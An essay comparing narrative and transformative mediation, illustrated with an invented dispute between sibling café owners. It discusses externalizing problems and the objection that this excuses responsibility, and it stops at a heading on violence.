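# Narrative Mediation and Transformative Mediation: Reshaping a Conflict Story or Following the Parties

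## Mediation and two models centred on the relationship

In mediation, a third person (the mediator) helps the people in a dispute (the parties) talk with each other and decide for themselves what to do. Parents, managers and friends have long done this informally, but the profession is much younger. *Clarifying the Theoretical Underpinnings of Mediation* (Della Noce, Bush and Folger, 2002) traces organised mediation in the United States to twentieth-century labour relations, followed by courts, civil rights disputes and community programmes.

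Mediators now work from several models, and two put the relationship between the parties ahead of the settlement. Transformative mediation, which the American scholars Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger set out in 1994, aims to improve how the parties deal with each other and leaves all direction to them. Narrative mediation, which John Winslade and Gerald Monk developed in New Zealand in the same decade, treats a conflict as a clash of stories and tries to reshape them. Both grew out of dissatisfaction with the same dominant practice, but they differ on how far a mediator may try to change a party's view of the conflict.

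An invented dispute illustrates the difference. Dana and Ravi, sister and brother, own a café. Ravi signed a lease on a second site and hid it from Dana for six weeks because he feared she would refuse. Dana says, "He's a liar and he has always walked all over me." Last winter, after a flood, she and Ravi kept the café open together for nine days.

### What a mediator does

If Dana took her brother to court, a judge would hear evidence about the lease and make a ruling that bound them both. An arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties agree in advance to accept, would do much the same less formally. A mediator has no power to rule. Winslade (2003), in *Discursive Positioning In Theory And Practice*, adds that mediators do not try to work out who is right or whose story is more factual. They help the parties talk about what matters most and make commitments for the future.

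The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) describe the mediator as an impartial outsider who helps the parties communicate and negotiate, and who encourages them to make their own decisions freely. They include agreement as one purpose among several, and only "when desired". Della Noce and colleagues' definition leaves the outcome even more open, since the mediator helps people understand their situation and decide what, if anything, to do about it.

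Advising is harder to separate from mediating, because the same lawyer may do both professionally. Under the American Bar Association's *A Lawyer’s Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), a lawyer who mediates may give the parties legal information and even an opinion on how a court would probably rule, but must not tell a party that a settlement is in that party's best interest. The British rule in the Family Mediation Council's *Code of Practice for Family Mediators* (2025) is stricter. A family mediator must not push people towards an outcome by predicting what a court would do, but may, with their consent, warn them that a court might not approve their proposed terms.

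The American opinion also requires a mediator who carries Ravi's position to Dana to be precise and avoid "any inappropriate gloss". The American Bar Association's reason applies well beyond lawyers. People discount what the other side tells them because they expect it to exaggerate, but they expect a neutral to be honest, so they tend to take a mediator's words at face value. The Association was concerned with false statements, chiefly about offers and the strength of a case, but a party who is less wary of a mediator's facts is presumably less wary of the mediator's choice of words too.

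### Self-determination and neutrality

Two terms recur in mediators' codes of conduct, and the dispute between the models is partly a dispute about what they cover.

The American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution define self-determination as each party making uncoerced, "free and informed choices" about the procedure and the result. This includes choosing the mediator, designing the process, and deciding whether to take part or leave. Some courts order people to attend mediation, but nobody can order them to reach an agreement. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) add that a mediator must never pressure parties to settle and must tell them they can reject any proposal, including the mediator's.

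The parties' control over the process has limits, however. The three American bodies accept that a mediator may have to balance the parties' wishes about procedure against the duty to run a sound process. The Family Mediation Council goes further and says that its mediators should consult the participants on the agenda and the order of issues but must not hand over control of the process.

None of these rules determines who decides how to describe the dispute. Somebody in the room will have to refer to Ravi's six weeks of silence, and could call it a lie, a secret or a failure of nerve. Each word makes some decisions look more reasonable than others. Understanding the disagreement between the two models therefore requires a wider definition of self-determination, as the parties' control over what they discuss, how they understand it and what they decide.

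Neutrality is the less settled term. The Family Mediation Council's code distinguishes it from impartiality. Under the code, neutrality means that the mediator must not impose a preferred outcome or influence anyone to adopt it, while impartiality means treating the people involved fairly and even-handedly. The American standards of 2005 set a duty of impartiality, defined as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice, but no separate duty of neutrality.

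An impartial mediator can still take an active role. Under the British code, family mediators must prevent intimidation, redress imbalances of power as far as they can, and keep the welfare of any children in view. The common core of neutrality is therefore that the mediator favours neither a party nor an outcome. There is dispute over whether neutrality also requires mediators to leave the content of the parties' accounts alone, and some critics doubt that any mediator could do so.

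### Problem-solving and the complaint about settlement

Mediators built the dominant practice, problem-solving mediation, from Roger Fisher and William Ury's book on negotiation, *Getting to Yes* (1981). It distinguishes a party's position (the demand) from the interests behind it (the needs, desires and fears that led to the demand). Winslade retells Fisher and Ury's example of two people in a library who quarrel over a window because one wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught. Leaving the window half open would make both of them uncomfortable. The librarian asks each of them the reason for their demand, then opens a window in the next room.

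A mediator in this model defines the problem in terms of interests and has the parties brainstorm options before judging any of them. Where interests do conflict, the mediator uses an outside standard, such as market prices, and works towards an agreement that serves both sides. In the café, the mediator might find that Dana wants a say over new debts and that Ravi wants room to expand. The session might end with a written rule about who can sign what.

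That could be an excellent rule, but Dana could sign it and still believe her brother is a liar. Critics in the 1990s complained about this kind of result. As Winslade reports it, Bush and Folger argued that aiming for settlement narrows the conversation from the moment the mediator starts to define the problem, because the mediator picks out the issues on which people can strike a deal. An apology, or the slow repair of trust, has no obvious place among those issues. The communication scholar Linda Putnam similarly argued that goal-directed thinking favours substantive issues over relationships and how people see themselves. Winslade also cites research by Kressel and colleagues in which the mediators most intent on settlement achieved fewer settlements, and less durable ones. If that holds generally, the problem-solving approach is worse even at producing settlements, but this research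 is thin support for so broad a conclusion.

Fisher and Ury did address feelings, but separately from the substance of the dispute. They advised helping people to let off steam and correcting their misperceptions. Winslade finds this inadequate, for a reason that closely fits Dana's case. Someone who is angry at being shut out of a decision is protesting about an injustice, and a mediator who treats the anger as pressure to release may seem patronising.

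Della Noce and colleagues raise a different concern, about power. Two negotiators can each choose whether to think in terms of interests. When a mediator applies the method to both of them, the mediator decides what their hidden interests are and when they have found them, and gains a personal stake in producing a solution. The complaint about settlement therefore includes a complaint about self-determination, and the two alternative models address both complaints to different degrees.

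### The transformative answer

*The Promise of Mediation* (1994), by the law professor Bush and the communication professor Folger, rests on the claim that people in a conflict mind how it changes them more than they mind the frustrated interest. Bush and Folger (2010), in *Transformative Mediation*, describe conflict as a crisis in human interaction. Each party feels weaker than before: confused, indecisive and no longer in control. Each also becomes self-absorbed, more suspicious of the other and less able to take in the other's point of view.

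The two effects reinforce each other. The weaker Dana feels, the more hostile and closed she becomes towards Ravi. He responds in kind, which makes her feel even weaker. Political scientists would call this escalation. Bush and Folger prefer "interactional degeneration", since the relationship continues and gets steadily worse.

The parties recover in the same two respects. *Empowerment* is a party's shift from weakness to strength, which shows as the party becomes calmer, clearer and more decisive. *Recognition* is the shift from self-absorption to openness to the other. Bush and Folger expect empowerment to come first usually, because people who feel shaky rarely reach out to an opponent, and they expect relapses. They define mediation as a process in which a third party helps the parties change their interaction "from negative and destructive to positive and constructive", and they insist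 that only the parties can make the shifts. Settlement is still welcome, and if Dana and Ravi recover their clarity and some openness to each other, they will very likely find terms for the lease themselves, provided acceptable terms exist.

As evidence that parties want their interaction repaired, Bush and Folger cite a study of the metaphors people use for conflict, in which almost all the negative ones expressed powerlessness or alienation from the other person. The study supports their account of how conflict feels, but it does not show that people would rather repair the interaction than settle the dispute.

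Bush and Folger also point to the United States Postal Service, which chose the transformative model for its workplace mediation programme. According to the research they cite, parties ranked a change in the interaction among their most important reasons for using mediation. This is more relevant evidence, although the programme offered no other kind of mediation for comparison. When explaining why the damage to interaction matters so deeply, Bush and Folger say openly that they have moved from research to "belief or ideology". They believe that people are fundamentally both autonomous and connected to others, and that conflict damages both sides of that nature at once.

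They hold that a mediator can practise only one model coherently at a time, though they do not claim that theirs is the only valid one.

### The narrative answer

Narrative mediation came out of counselling. In the 1980s Michael White in Australia and David Epston in New Zealand developed narrative therapy, a form of family therapy best known for talking about a problem as separate from the person who has it. Winslade was a school counsellor who, by his own account, drifted into conflict work out of impatience. When students, parents or teachers complained to him about somebody, he began offering them a meeting with that person. In the mid-1990s he and Monk joined about a dozen people in Hamilton to form Waikato Mediation Services, which worked in schools, organisations, community disputes and restorative justice. The group drew increasingly on narrative therapy.

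Narrative mediation also built on the research of Sara Cobb, who had begun to study mediation sessions as storytelling in the United States. With Janet Rifkin and Jonathan Millen, she suggested that the party who speaks first sets the frame, and the second speaker has to struggle to argue outside it. If Dana opens with "He's a liar", Ravi will probably spend his turn on whether he is one. Winslade credits Cobb with showing that a narrative perspective could make sense of what happens in mediation, but he thought its consequences for practice were still relatively unclear. He and Monk tried to work them out in articles with their colleague Alison Cotter and then in two books, *Narrative Mediation* (2000) and *Practicing Narrative Mediation* (2008).

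Their objection to problem-solving goes beyond the complaint about settlement. Fisher and Ury treat interests as the foundation of a dispute. Winslade thinks interests themselves have a history, because what Dana and Ravi each feel entitled to depends partly on ideas they have absorbed about families, loyalty and who in a business gets to take the risks. He therefore sees certain advantages in the transformative model but still finds many of the old assumptions in it. A mediator who wants to open the parties' absorbed ideas to question has to do more with their accounts than make room for them.

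The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts forbids mediators to provide therapy, which is awkward for narrative mediators because they take their methods from therapists. Winslade would presumably reply that mediation has a narrower aim, since it works on one conflict for a limited time. But that aim does not settle what the methods may do to a party's story during mediation.

The two kinds of mediator would respond differently to Dana's sentence. A transformative mediator would follow it wherever she took it. A narrative mediator would also notice that a brother who has "always" walked all over her is hard to reconcile with the nine days after the flood, and would sooner or later ask about those days. If Dana then began to speak of Ravi differently, she might have recovered something true that her anger had pushed aside, or she might have picked up a kinder version from a skilled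 professional who wanted her to have it. The same doubt about whether a helper may reshape a person's account of a conflict arises when the listener is a friend, a therapist or an AI system.

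## Conflict as competing stories

A narrative mediator asks about the flood because of a theory of what a conflict is. Nobody could tell all of Dana and Ravi's years of shared history. Anyone who tells a story about those years has to select events, arrange them so that earlier ones lead to later ones, and cast the people as characters. The story usually has a moral too. *Subversive Stories and Hegemonic Tales*, an article on the sociology of narrative, describes narrative order as both temporal and moral.

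Dana does all of this in eleven words. She includes the hidden lease and omits the nine days. Her "always" makes the lease the latest event in a long series. She casts Ravi as the offender and herself as the person he wronged, and the moral is that she would be a fool to trust him with the business. Narrative mediators call this a conflict-saturated story, an account of a relationship that includes only the events that fit the conflict. Ravi will have his own story, perhaps about a sister who turned down so many ideas that he stopped asking.

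Narrative mediators claim that a party's story shapes the relationship as well as describing it. Winslade and Monk (2008), in *How to Work with Conflict Stories*, object to treating the story as something that hides the facts, because people act on the stories they tell. If Dana believes that her brother Ravi is a liar, she will start checking the invoices. Ravi will feel watched and tell her less, and she will treat his silence as more evidence. By then her story is partly true, because acting on it has made him less open with her.

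Winslade and Monk draw here on the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who distinguished two modes of thought. In paradigmatic thought, the kind scientists use, people look for the causes and general patterns behind events. In narrative thought, they consider what people intend and what becomes of those intentions when something goes wrong. A mediator thinking paradigmatically about the lease would ask what caused the breakdown in communication, while one thinking narratively would ask what Ravi was trying to do when he signed and what Dana was trying to protect. Winslade concludes that a mediator can worry less about a conflict's underlying causes and more about finding a way forward that has room for both parties' intentions.

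He adds an idea from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who suggested explaining why something persists by asking what restrains the alternatives. At the café, the conflict story restrains Dana and Ravi from noticing how they cooperate, and a mediator might weaken that story without establishing how the quarrel began. This may make the mediator's job seem easier than it is, because if the café is losing money, the losses will keep causing quarrels whatever story the owners tell.

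### Discourse and essentialism

The brother who walks all over his sister in Dana's story is a stock character. Winslade and Monk point out that people in conflict borrow such characters, including the controlling husband, the punitive boss and the noisy neighbour, because a familiar plot is easier to tell and wins support more readily from friends, relatives and even mediators. These plots carry assumptions about how people should behave, which Winslade and Monk call *discourse*.

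Narrative mediators take the term "discourse" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who defined discourses as "practices that systematically form the objects of which they speak". Winslade explains that discourses are practices because speaking is a way of acting on the world. They are systematic because many people share and repeat them, so it makes no sense to speak of a private discourse. In an example he borrows from the psychologist Vivien Burr, people who talk about drunkenness as a moral failing tend to imprison drunks, while people who talk about it as an illness tend to treat them.

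In mediation, Winslade and Monk mostly have in mind things that everybody supposedly knows, such as "family loyalty is of primary importance", "hard work brings rewards" and the more contentious "a man should be the head of the household". People often call such assumptions natural, which makes them hard to question. In the café dispute, an assumption about family loyalty supports Dana, since a loyal brother would have told her, while one about enterprise supports Ravi, since people who build businesses back their own judgement. Assumptions about gender may also be involved, if both grew up expecting the brother to take the risks and the sister to keep the books.

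This way of thinking conflicts with *essentialism*, the habit of explaining what people do by what they are. "He's an aggressive person", "He's a liar" and "Those two have a personality conflict" are essentialist explanations. Winslade and Monk call such explanations inside-out. They prefer to work from the outside in, seeing people's interests, emotions and behaviour as formed in a culture and its relationships before people make them their own.

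The practical case for avoiding essentialism does not depend on Foucault. If Dana sees Ravi as a liar by nature, she has no reason to listen to him, since anything he says may be another lie. Stokoe (2026), in *Narratives in the Wild*, found something similar in recordings of hundreds of telephone calls from people in neighbour disputes to British mediation services. When mediators asked what callers had already tried, callers described failed attempts to talk, often adding something about the neighbour's character, such as "she's the kind of person you can't talk to". This made it harder for mediators to offer mediation, which consists of talking. Because the calls were real, they are good evidence that describing someone's character can rule out options within minutes, but they show much less about whether culture produced the callers' anger.

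### Positions and position calls

Narrative mediation relies mainly on the concept of *discursive positioning*, which Bronwyn Davies and Rom Harré developed in 1990. Whenever people speak, they take up a role and assign roles to others. Winslade calls the assignment a *position call*. Rosenbluth (2018), in *A House Divided*, warns against confusing this with a "position" in problem-solving mediation, which is the outcome a party first asks for.

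Dana's sentence gives her the role of the injured party, who is entitled to sympathy and some kind of amends. She does not need to explain her own conduct, because people do not ask victims what they did to deserve the harm. The sentence makes Ravi the villain and leaves him little room to be anything else, because "is" makes lying part of his nature and "always" rules out exceptions. Dana says "he", not "you", so she is speaking about Ravi to the mediator, whom she invites to act as a judge or a rescuer.

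Ravi could now confess and accept that he is a liar. He could deny it, but then the conversation will be about his honesty, and he will probably lose because he did hide the lease. He could counterattack with "You've never let me do anything", which makes him the victim and Dana the villain but keeps the same two roles. If he says nothing, he will look guilty. Something like "I hid it because I was afraid you'd say no, and I'm ashamed of that" might help, but after Dana's opening it is likely to sound like an excuse.

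Winslade thinks narrow roles keep conflicts going. People instinctively refuse a role that is too narrow for them, and their refusal usually puts the other person in an equally narrow one. For example, someone who says "I am just trying to be reasonable here" implies that the other person is not. A long enough exchange of this kind can itself be a conflict, even when the words are mild.

Stokoe quotes a recorded mediation between three residents of a sheltered housing development who were in dispute over their shared garden. The mediator was still introducing the session when one resident, Gary, said that one of the other two had destroyed his £250 bike. Henry, one of the two, answered at once, "You must be joking." Stokoe uses the exchange to show how hard it is to keep storytelling orderly and does not mention positioning theory, but the exchange fits the theory well because the accusation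 left Henry little choice but to confess or deny it. Winslade also cites a 1994 study of child custody mediations by Manusov and colleagues, who found that particular kinds of accusation made particular kinds of reply more likely, and that the replies affected how the accuser then responded.

If people can speak only from roles that their culture and their opponents supply, they may not be choosing anything. Winslade asks whether discourse has become a new form of predestination. He answers that several discourses are always available, so a person can decline one role and speak from another. For example, a white television reporter asked the boxer Mike Tyson where all the rage within him came from. Tyson smiled and said that she was "so white" to ask him that, which turned a question about his psychology into one about race.

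A listener can also offer someone a better role. Winslade retells an incident from a special school, where a young man was on the roof, screaming and threatening to burn the building down. The educator Cath Laws spoke to him as someone protesting about an injustice to a friend, which was how he saw it himself, and he came down. This is a single anecdote, and he might have come down anyway, but it illustrates what Winslade means by agency, a person's ability to make decisions about their own life from within a social situation. Winslade treats agency as always partial and dependent to some extent on what other people's words allow a person to do.

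### Why some stories are hard to dislodge

Ravi could presumably tell his own version, and the mediator will certainly invite him to. In *Empowerment and Mediation* (1993) and an article the following year, Cobb explained why this may not help him much. Winslade's summary of her work identifies three important features of conflict stories.

One is coherence, which means that the plot, characters and theme support each other and the story fits with others that the family or the wider culture already tells. Dana's version is very coherent because in it Ravi lied because he is a liar, and the lie proves that he is one. If the family has always told stories about how Ravi got away with things as a boy, her version will seem even more plausible.

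Another is closure, the shutting out of other interpretations. A story has weak points that leave room for a different interpretation, and its teller needs to close them. The nine days after the flood are a weak point in Dana's story, but she could close it quickly by saying that Ravi stayed only to protect his own money.

Cobb's remaining feature is interdependence. The victim's role depends on the villain's, so Dana cannot stop treating Ravi as the villain without putting her own role as victim at risk. If she accepts that he was frightened rather than deceitful, someone may ask whether she might have been what frightened him.

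Parties rarely have these advantages in equal measure. Winslade and Monk credit Cobb with observing that some stories are more coherent than others, and add that people have rehearsed some more often. Dana can tell her story in one sentence. Ravi has to explain why he meant to tell her, why he put it off and why each week made it harder, which makes him look weak. He is at a further disadvantage if Dana speaks first.

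Cobb's view of empowerment follows from this inequality. In Winslade's summary, uneven coherence and closure can make one party's position look more legitimate than the other's, and dividing the time fairly will not correct this. Giving each person an uninterrupted turn may therefore not empower them, although mediators often assume that it does. Cobb wants mediators to take some responsibility for how the stories develop and to ask questions that unsettle an account that has closed too firmly. Cobb (2013), in *Narrative "Braiding" and the Role of Public Officials*, later applied the point to public meetings, where people who are busy answering accusations may speak at length without developing a story of their own. In an editorial, *Engaging Conflict Narratives* (2016), she describes agency as the capacity to tell one's experience as a story "and have it elaborated by others".

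Cobb's idea of empowerment is more demanding than the transformative one because a party's power depends partly on what other people do with the party's story. Dana could become stronger in Bush and Folger's sense even if Ravi paid no attention. Cobb's account therefore gives the mediator a reason to intervene in the content, which transformative mediators would rather leave alone.

A weakness of Cobb's account is that a story may be coherent, closed and hard to dislodge because it is accurate. A woman whose partner has beaten her for years may tell a tidy story about a victim and a villain. Training slides from the Institute for Integrated Transitions' *Features of Narrative Structure and Dynamics* (2023) present simplicity and coherence as the problem with conflict narratives and complexity as the solution. A mediator who applied that advice without judgement would complicate the woman's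 story when she most needs someone to believe it. A story's structure does not show whether it is a distortion, so mediators have to judge that in some other way.

### The same quarrel in three theories

The theory behind problem-solving mediation is that conflict comes from incompatible interests. A mediator who holds this theory will ask about the rent on the second site and who is liable for it, and will take "liar" as a sign that Dana is upset and little more. The theory has trouble explaining why a party would turn down a good offer. A Colorado bar journal article, *Once Upon a Mediation* (2019), argues that narrative helps explain why someone might reject a settlement that looks economically favourable but offends their own sense of fairness.

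A defender of interests could reasonably reply that fairness is also an interest, although a theory that counts every motive as an interest no longer predicts very much. Cobb argues in response that parties first try to establish that they are legitimate people with a legitimate complaint, and can describe their interests only once they have done so. Otherwise they may reach an agreement while each keeps a story that discredits the other.

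Transformative mediators would hear weakness and self-absorption in Dana's sentence. Narrative mediators may hear them too, but they would also examine the roles Dana assigns in it and the events it leaves out. They listen for both the conflict story and traces of a different story in the same words, a practice they call double listening.

The two relational theories also disagree about cause and effect. Suppose that after an hour Dana says, "He does walk over me, but he was good in the flood." On the transformative account, she has recovered some strength, which lets her be fair to her brother. Winslade and Monk would expect the story, or her place in it, to change first, after which "the emotions will follow". Both might be right, for different people or at different moments in the same session. Dana's remark would not show which change came first, and asking her would not settle it, because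 her explanation would be another story.

### Whether stories produce interests and feelings

The narrative theory's boldest claim is that discourse produces people's interests and feelings. That claim needs more support, though it is hard to deny a weaker version, that stories affect which interests people press and how strongly they feel about them.

Winslade's best example comes from a mediation he took part in. Land with a swimming pool on it had recently come under a *wairua tapu*, a pronouncement of sacredness, and Māori members of a school community disagreed over how to observe it, particularly over whether the children could swim in the pool. He argues that no one could have predicted these claims from a theory of universal human needs, since they came from a particular tribal history and from Māori ideas about the sacred. Winslade (2006), in *Mediation with a Focus on Discursive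 Positioning*, similarly argues that the interest-based model embodies one cultural viewpoint.

He therefore prefers to speak of "entitlements". A need sounds biological and is awkward to dispute. An entitlement is something a person has assumed or been granted by others, so a mediator can ask where it came from. Winslade observes that in divorce mediation, men claim more often than women that child care should not harm their careers. If both need a career, the difference must lie in what each feels able to claim. A mediator in the café dispute could ask how Ravi came to think he could sign a lease alone, and whether Dana would have felt free to do the same.

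These examples show that culture supplies the content of some interests and makes some people bolder in pressing them, but not that it supplies all interests. Dana needs an income no matter how anyone describes her brother. Feelings also vary in how much they depend on culture. To feel betrayed, Dana must have some idea of what brothers owe their sisters, and she could have learned a different one, whereas fear of a raised fist requires very little cultural learning.

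Discourse theorists disagree about how far the claim extends. Winslade reports that Lilie Chouliaraki and Norman Fairclough think people can interact without discourse, for instance by tidying a house together, while Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe consider even the tidying part of discourse. He does not take a side, arguing that mediation is conversation anyway and a mediator can only work with what people say. This is a sensible defence of the method, but it also suggests that a narrative mediator could drop the bold premise and still ask Dana about the flood.

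An obvious objection is that some conflicts are about money, safety or facts. A new story will not pay the rent on the second site. If Ravi had threatened Dana, she would need protection before a richer account of him. Whether somebody destroyed Gary's bike is a question of fact. One of Cobb's own cases can support the objection. In 2007 and 2008, Prince William County in Virginia debated a resolution that let the police stop anyone and ask for proof of citizenship. Cobb uses the public meetings to show, persuasively, how a bad forum hardens opposing stories. But by her account, the resolution was repealed after the police chief had argued for repeal and studies had examined the economic costs and social harm. Evidence about consequences seems to have mattered at least as much as any change in how the two sides saw each other.

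Winslade and Monk reply that a person's position in a story is "real in its effects", yet can change. They make this point about feelings, but it applies more widely. They do not think that calling something a story makes it imaginary, or that a mediator should ignore strong feelings. The lease and the debt exist. Whether the debt is a betrayal, a gamble or a clumsy attempt to rescue the café depends on how Dana and Ravi tell it, and how they tell it will affect their decisions about the second site. The mediator cannot leave the lease out, because Winslade requires the new story to include the significant events of the old one in a way that makes sense to both parties. This limits invention, but leaves open whether a helpful story must also be true.

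Research that Cobb describes in her editorial gives the reply some support. After the war in Bosnia, institutions designed programmes that treated women as victims of war crimes. Cobb makes clear that they were victims. But when the researcher Jessica Smith had women photograph their own lives and talk about the pictures, they described themselves as strong and able to respond to hardship. Their descriptions went beyond the official account without making the crimes any less real.

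The reply is convincing when people agree on what happened but disagree about what it means. This is roughly the situation in the café, since Ravi admits that he hid the lease. The reply does not help much with Gary's bike, because Henry denies the act itself and a mediator has no power to find out who is telling the truth. When one party is in danger, focusing on the story may do harm, because a kinder account of a violent person could persuade someone to stay where that person can hurt them.

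## Speaking of the problem as separate from the people

A mediator who does not want to debate whether Ravi is a liar still needs a way to talk about what has gone wrong. Narrative mediators do this by *externalizing*, which means speaking of the problem as separate from the people, as something that acts on them and that they can respond to. White and Epston (1990), the founders of narrative therapy, defined externalizing as encouraging people "to objectify and, at times, to personify" the problems that oppress them. They expected this to make qualities that had seemed fixed in a person or a relationship less fixed.

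White developed the practice in the early 1980s, at first with children. In White and Morgan's *Narrative Therapy with Children and their Families* (2006), he describes Richard, a fearful seven-year-old who hardly slept. White asked him to paint his fears and name them, and together they worked out what the fears were up to. Richard decided it was unfair of the fears to take away his sleep. He planned to shut them in a box each night and let them out to play before school, and within weeks he was free of them. White later identified four stages in such conversations: naming the problem, tracing its effects, judging those effects and explaining the judgement.

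Hilker (2005) reports in *Making Trouble for Problems* that when David Epston asked White where his work would be without this way of talking, White answered "Nowhere!" Lundby (2016), however, says in *Creating different versions of life* that externalizing is never a goal in itself and that narrative therapists do not always use it.

The basic change is grammatical. *Externalising* (Carey and Russell, 2002) explains that therapists turn the adjectives people apply to themselves into nouns. If a client says "I am a depressed person", the therapist might ask how long the depression has been influencing them. Dana's "He's a liar" could similarly become "How has the distrust been affecting you both?" This question drops the verb "is" and treats Dana and Ravi as both affected by the problem, rather than as accuser and accused. The grammatical change alone does not require the mediator to treat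 them alike. The mediator could have asked how the lying had affected Dana, but chose a wording that put her and Ravi on the same side.

Findlay (2015), in *Naming problems as political action*, calls externalizing a position to work from, not a statement of truth. People can therefore speak of distrust as separate from those who feel it without having to believe that it exists apart from them.

### From a name to a reason

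Winslade and Monk adapted White's stages for mediation. In their *Mediação narrativa* (2016), the mediator first hears both parties' stories and then suggests a name for the problem. The mediator might say that mistrust and disrespect seem significant for both of them, and ask whether those words make sense or whether they prefer others. In the café dispute, the mediator could ask, "What would you call this thing that has come between you since the lease?" This question assumes that there is one problem, that it lies between Dana and Ravi, and that it is no older than the lease. Dana, who said "always", might reject all three assumptions. One sample question in Hayward's *Externalising Conversations Map* (2023) assumes less, asking what the person would call the problem they are struggling with.

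The words should be the parties' own if possible. Carey and Russell doubt that a client who talks of "an anxiety disorder" came up with the term, and would look for something closer to the person's experience, such as "the wobbles". They reason that people tend to leave disorders to professionals but may well have ideas about how to deal with the wobbles.

Once the parties have named the problem, the mediator asks about its history. "How long has the distrust been around?" implies that there was a time before it, so it cannot simply be what Dana and Ravi are like together. Winslade and Monk also ask about the future, for example where the parties will be in six months or two years if things keep getting worse. This question assumes that the quarrel has a direction and that someone could change it.

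*Mapping the effects* usually takes longer. Winslade and Monk list sleep, friendships, finances, family life and confidence in other people among the areas to ask about. The mediator might ask Dana, "What has the distrust got you doing that you'd rather not do?" She might mention checking the invoices at midnight. The question presupposes that she dislikes some of her own conduct. "Who else has noticed it?" presupposes that the harm has spread, perhaps to the staff, who have learned not to mention one owner to the other.

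Winslade and Monk argue that people in a conflict focus so closely on the other person's wrongdoing that they overlook how the conflict is harming them. When they add up the harm, they become more willing to try something else. Winslade and Monk also want parties to see that some of their suffering comes from their own narratives. A mediator would need tact to tell Dana this, because she could reasonably hear it as blame for being upset that her brother deceived her.

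The mediator then asks whether the parties accept these effects: "Is that all right with you, or would you rather it went no further?" This implies that they have a say. The question is fair only if the mediator will accept a mixed answer. Carey and Russell give the example of someone who wants to be rid of "the worthlessness" but keep the habit of reflecting on how their actions affect others. Similarly, Dana may want to sleep again but keep checking the invoices.

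Finally, the mediator asks "Why isn't it all right with you?", on the assumption that an objection rests on something the person values. Winslade and Pangborn (2015), in *Narrative Conflict Coaching*, explain that the question lets people express the values, beliefs and intentions behind their judgement. Ravi might say that he does not want to be a brother whose sister has to check up on him. Answers like this are a starting point for the alternative story that the mediator hopes to build with the parties.

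In *Conversations with divorced parents*, the Norwegian counsellor Løge (2007) took two real parties, Robert and Solveig, through these steps. They had divorced nine and a half years earlier and had three sons, and Robert wanted to become the boys' main carer. A first joint meeting with another counsellor had gone badly, so Løge began by seeing them separately.

Robert complained of Solveig's "mess and chaos". Løge asked what the mess and chaos had done to his thinking, and Robert came to call the problem "Distrust". He said it made him irritable, angry and powerless, which he disliked because he wanted Solveig's respect and did not want the boys to witness the quarrels. Solveig called her problem "Suspicion". It made her anxious and led her to avoid Robert, which cut the boys off from their father. She concluded that since the boys were doing well, she should think better of herself as a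 mother.

Robert began by describing what was wrong with Solveig and ended by describing something that had happened to his own thinking. An accusation would probably not have led him to do this. But Løge's question also changed the subject, and neither name for the problem reflects that he left when the twins were six months old, or whether his complaint about the household was fair. Changing the subject was reasonable here because Løge had satisfied herself that the boys were well cared for and not being abused. When she later proposed to explore the parents' skills, Robert replied, "I hope you don't forget the problems!"

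### Three things it resembles

In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury advise negotiators to separate the people from the problem, which sounds like the same idea. By the problem they mean the matter under negotiation, such as the lease and who pays for it, and they keep feelings and the relationship apart from it. A narrative mediator, however, wants to name the distrust between Dana and Ravi as the problem, though Fisher and Ury would count that distrust as a people matter.

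Psychoanalysts use "externalization" for something they usually try to undo. A person who cannot bear a feeling or fault in themselves locates it in the outside world, as when a quarrelsome man finds all his colleagues quarrelsome. He does this unconsciously, whereas a narrative mediator and the parties openly adopt their way of speaking. Clinical Philosophy's blog post *A Meta-Perspective on Externalisation* (2008) suggests how both traditions could be right. Externalizing helps people who take too much responsibility, such as a child who is ashamed of soiling and cannot yet control it, but it harms people who are already avoiding guilt they ought to feel. The suggestion is sensible but hard for mediators to apply, because they may have one person of each kind in the room. Dana may not need any relief from guilt, for example, and Ravi may be too glad to have it.

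Externalizing also resembles blaming circumstances. Ravi might say that he signed because the landlord wanted an answer by Friday, and the conversation could end there. An externalizing conversation is supposed to continue, with the mediator asking what the people did in response to the problem and what they want to do now. The resemblance is still fairly close, since Carey and Russell describe problems as products of culture and history, and a party looking for an excuse could use that description as easily as the landlord's deadline.

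### The objection from responsibility

Critics can turn this resemblance into an argument against the whole practice:

1. Externalizing treats the problem as what acts. The secrecy kept the lease from Dana.
2. People are answerable for what they do, and not for what something else does.
3. Ravi is therefore not answerable for keeping the lease from Dana.
4. But somebody owes Dana an answer, and secrecy cannot explain itself, apologise or repay her.

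If the argument is sound, the mediator has taken something from Dana while appearing to favour nobody.

Some narrative writing invites the objection that separating the problem from people excuses them from responsibility. Findlay overheard a student reason that nobody has to change, since the person is not the problem. He replies that people can change if they wish, but agrees that narrative therapy does not require it. Winslade and Monk do not ask people to take responsibility for the conflict. They say the mediator asks what the named problem is doing to the parties, rather than what the parties have been doing to each other, and they count it as an advantage that both sides can save face.

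Carey and Russell would reject the argument's opening premise. Externalizing, they write, "is not about separating people from their actions, or the real effects". Whether a mediator stays within that limit depends on the wording. "The distrust has kept you both awake" doesn't separate anyone from their actions, but "The secrecy kept the lease from Dana" does, because "secrecy" is a name for what Ravi was doing. A mediator can avoid most of the difficulty by externalizing what has developed between the parties and keeping a person as the subject of verbs such as "hid" and "signed".

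Narrative practitioners also reply, more boldly, that distance from a problem increases a person's responsibility for how they respond to it. Tomm, who worked with White early on, describes externalizing in *A Reflection on Externalizing* (2025) as a way to enhance personal agency. Calling Ravi a liar can also excuse him, because it implies that hiding things is simply what he does and nobody can expect anything else. If he instead went along with secrecy, he could have stopped on any day of those six weeks.

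Suppose the mediator asks Ravi, "What did the fear of her refusal talk you into?" He might answer, "Into saying nothing. I nearly told her twice, and I didn't." He would probably have admitted less while defending himself against being called a liar. But he might also say, "It was the fear. I couldn't help it." If the mediator then moved straight on to the effects of fear, that would confirm the excuse. Asking instead what happened on the days he nearly told her might still bring out the admission.

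So the reply is partly right. It explains how Ravi can become more responsible for what he does next, and why he may find it easier to be honest when his whole character is not being judged. It does not guarantee that he will answer for what he has already done, which is what Dana is waiting for. There is also little evidence on how often people respond in the better way. Hilker found that support for externalizing came mostly from practitioners' descriptions and clients' anecdotes, and that systematic research was limited.

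### When the problem is violence

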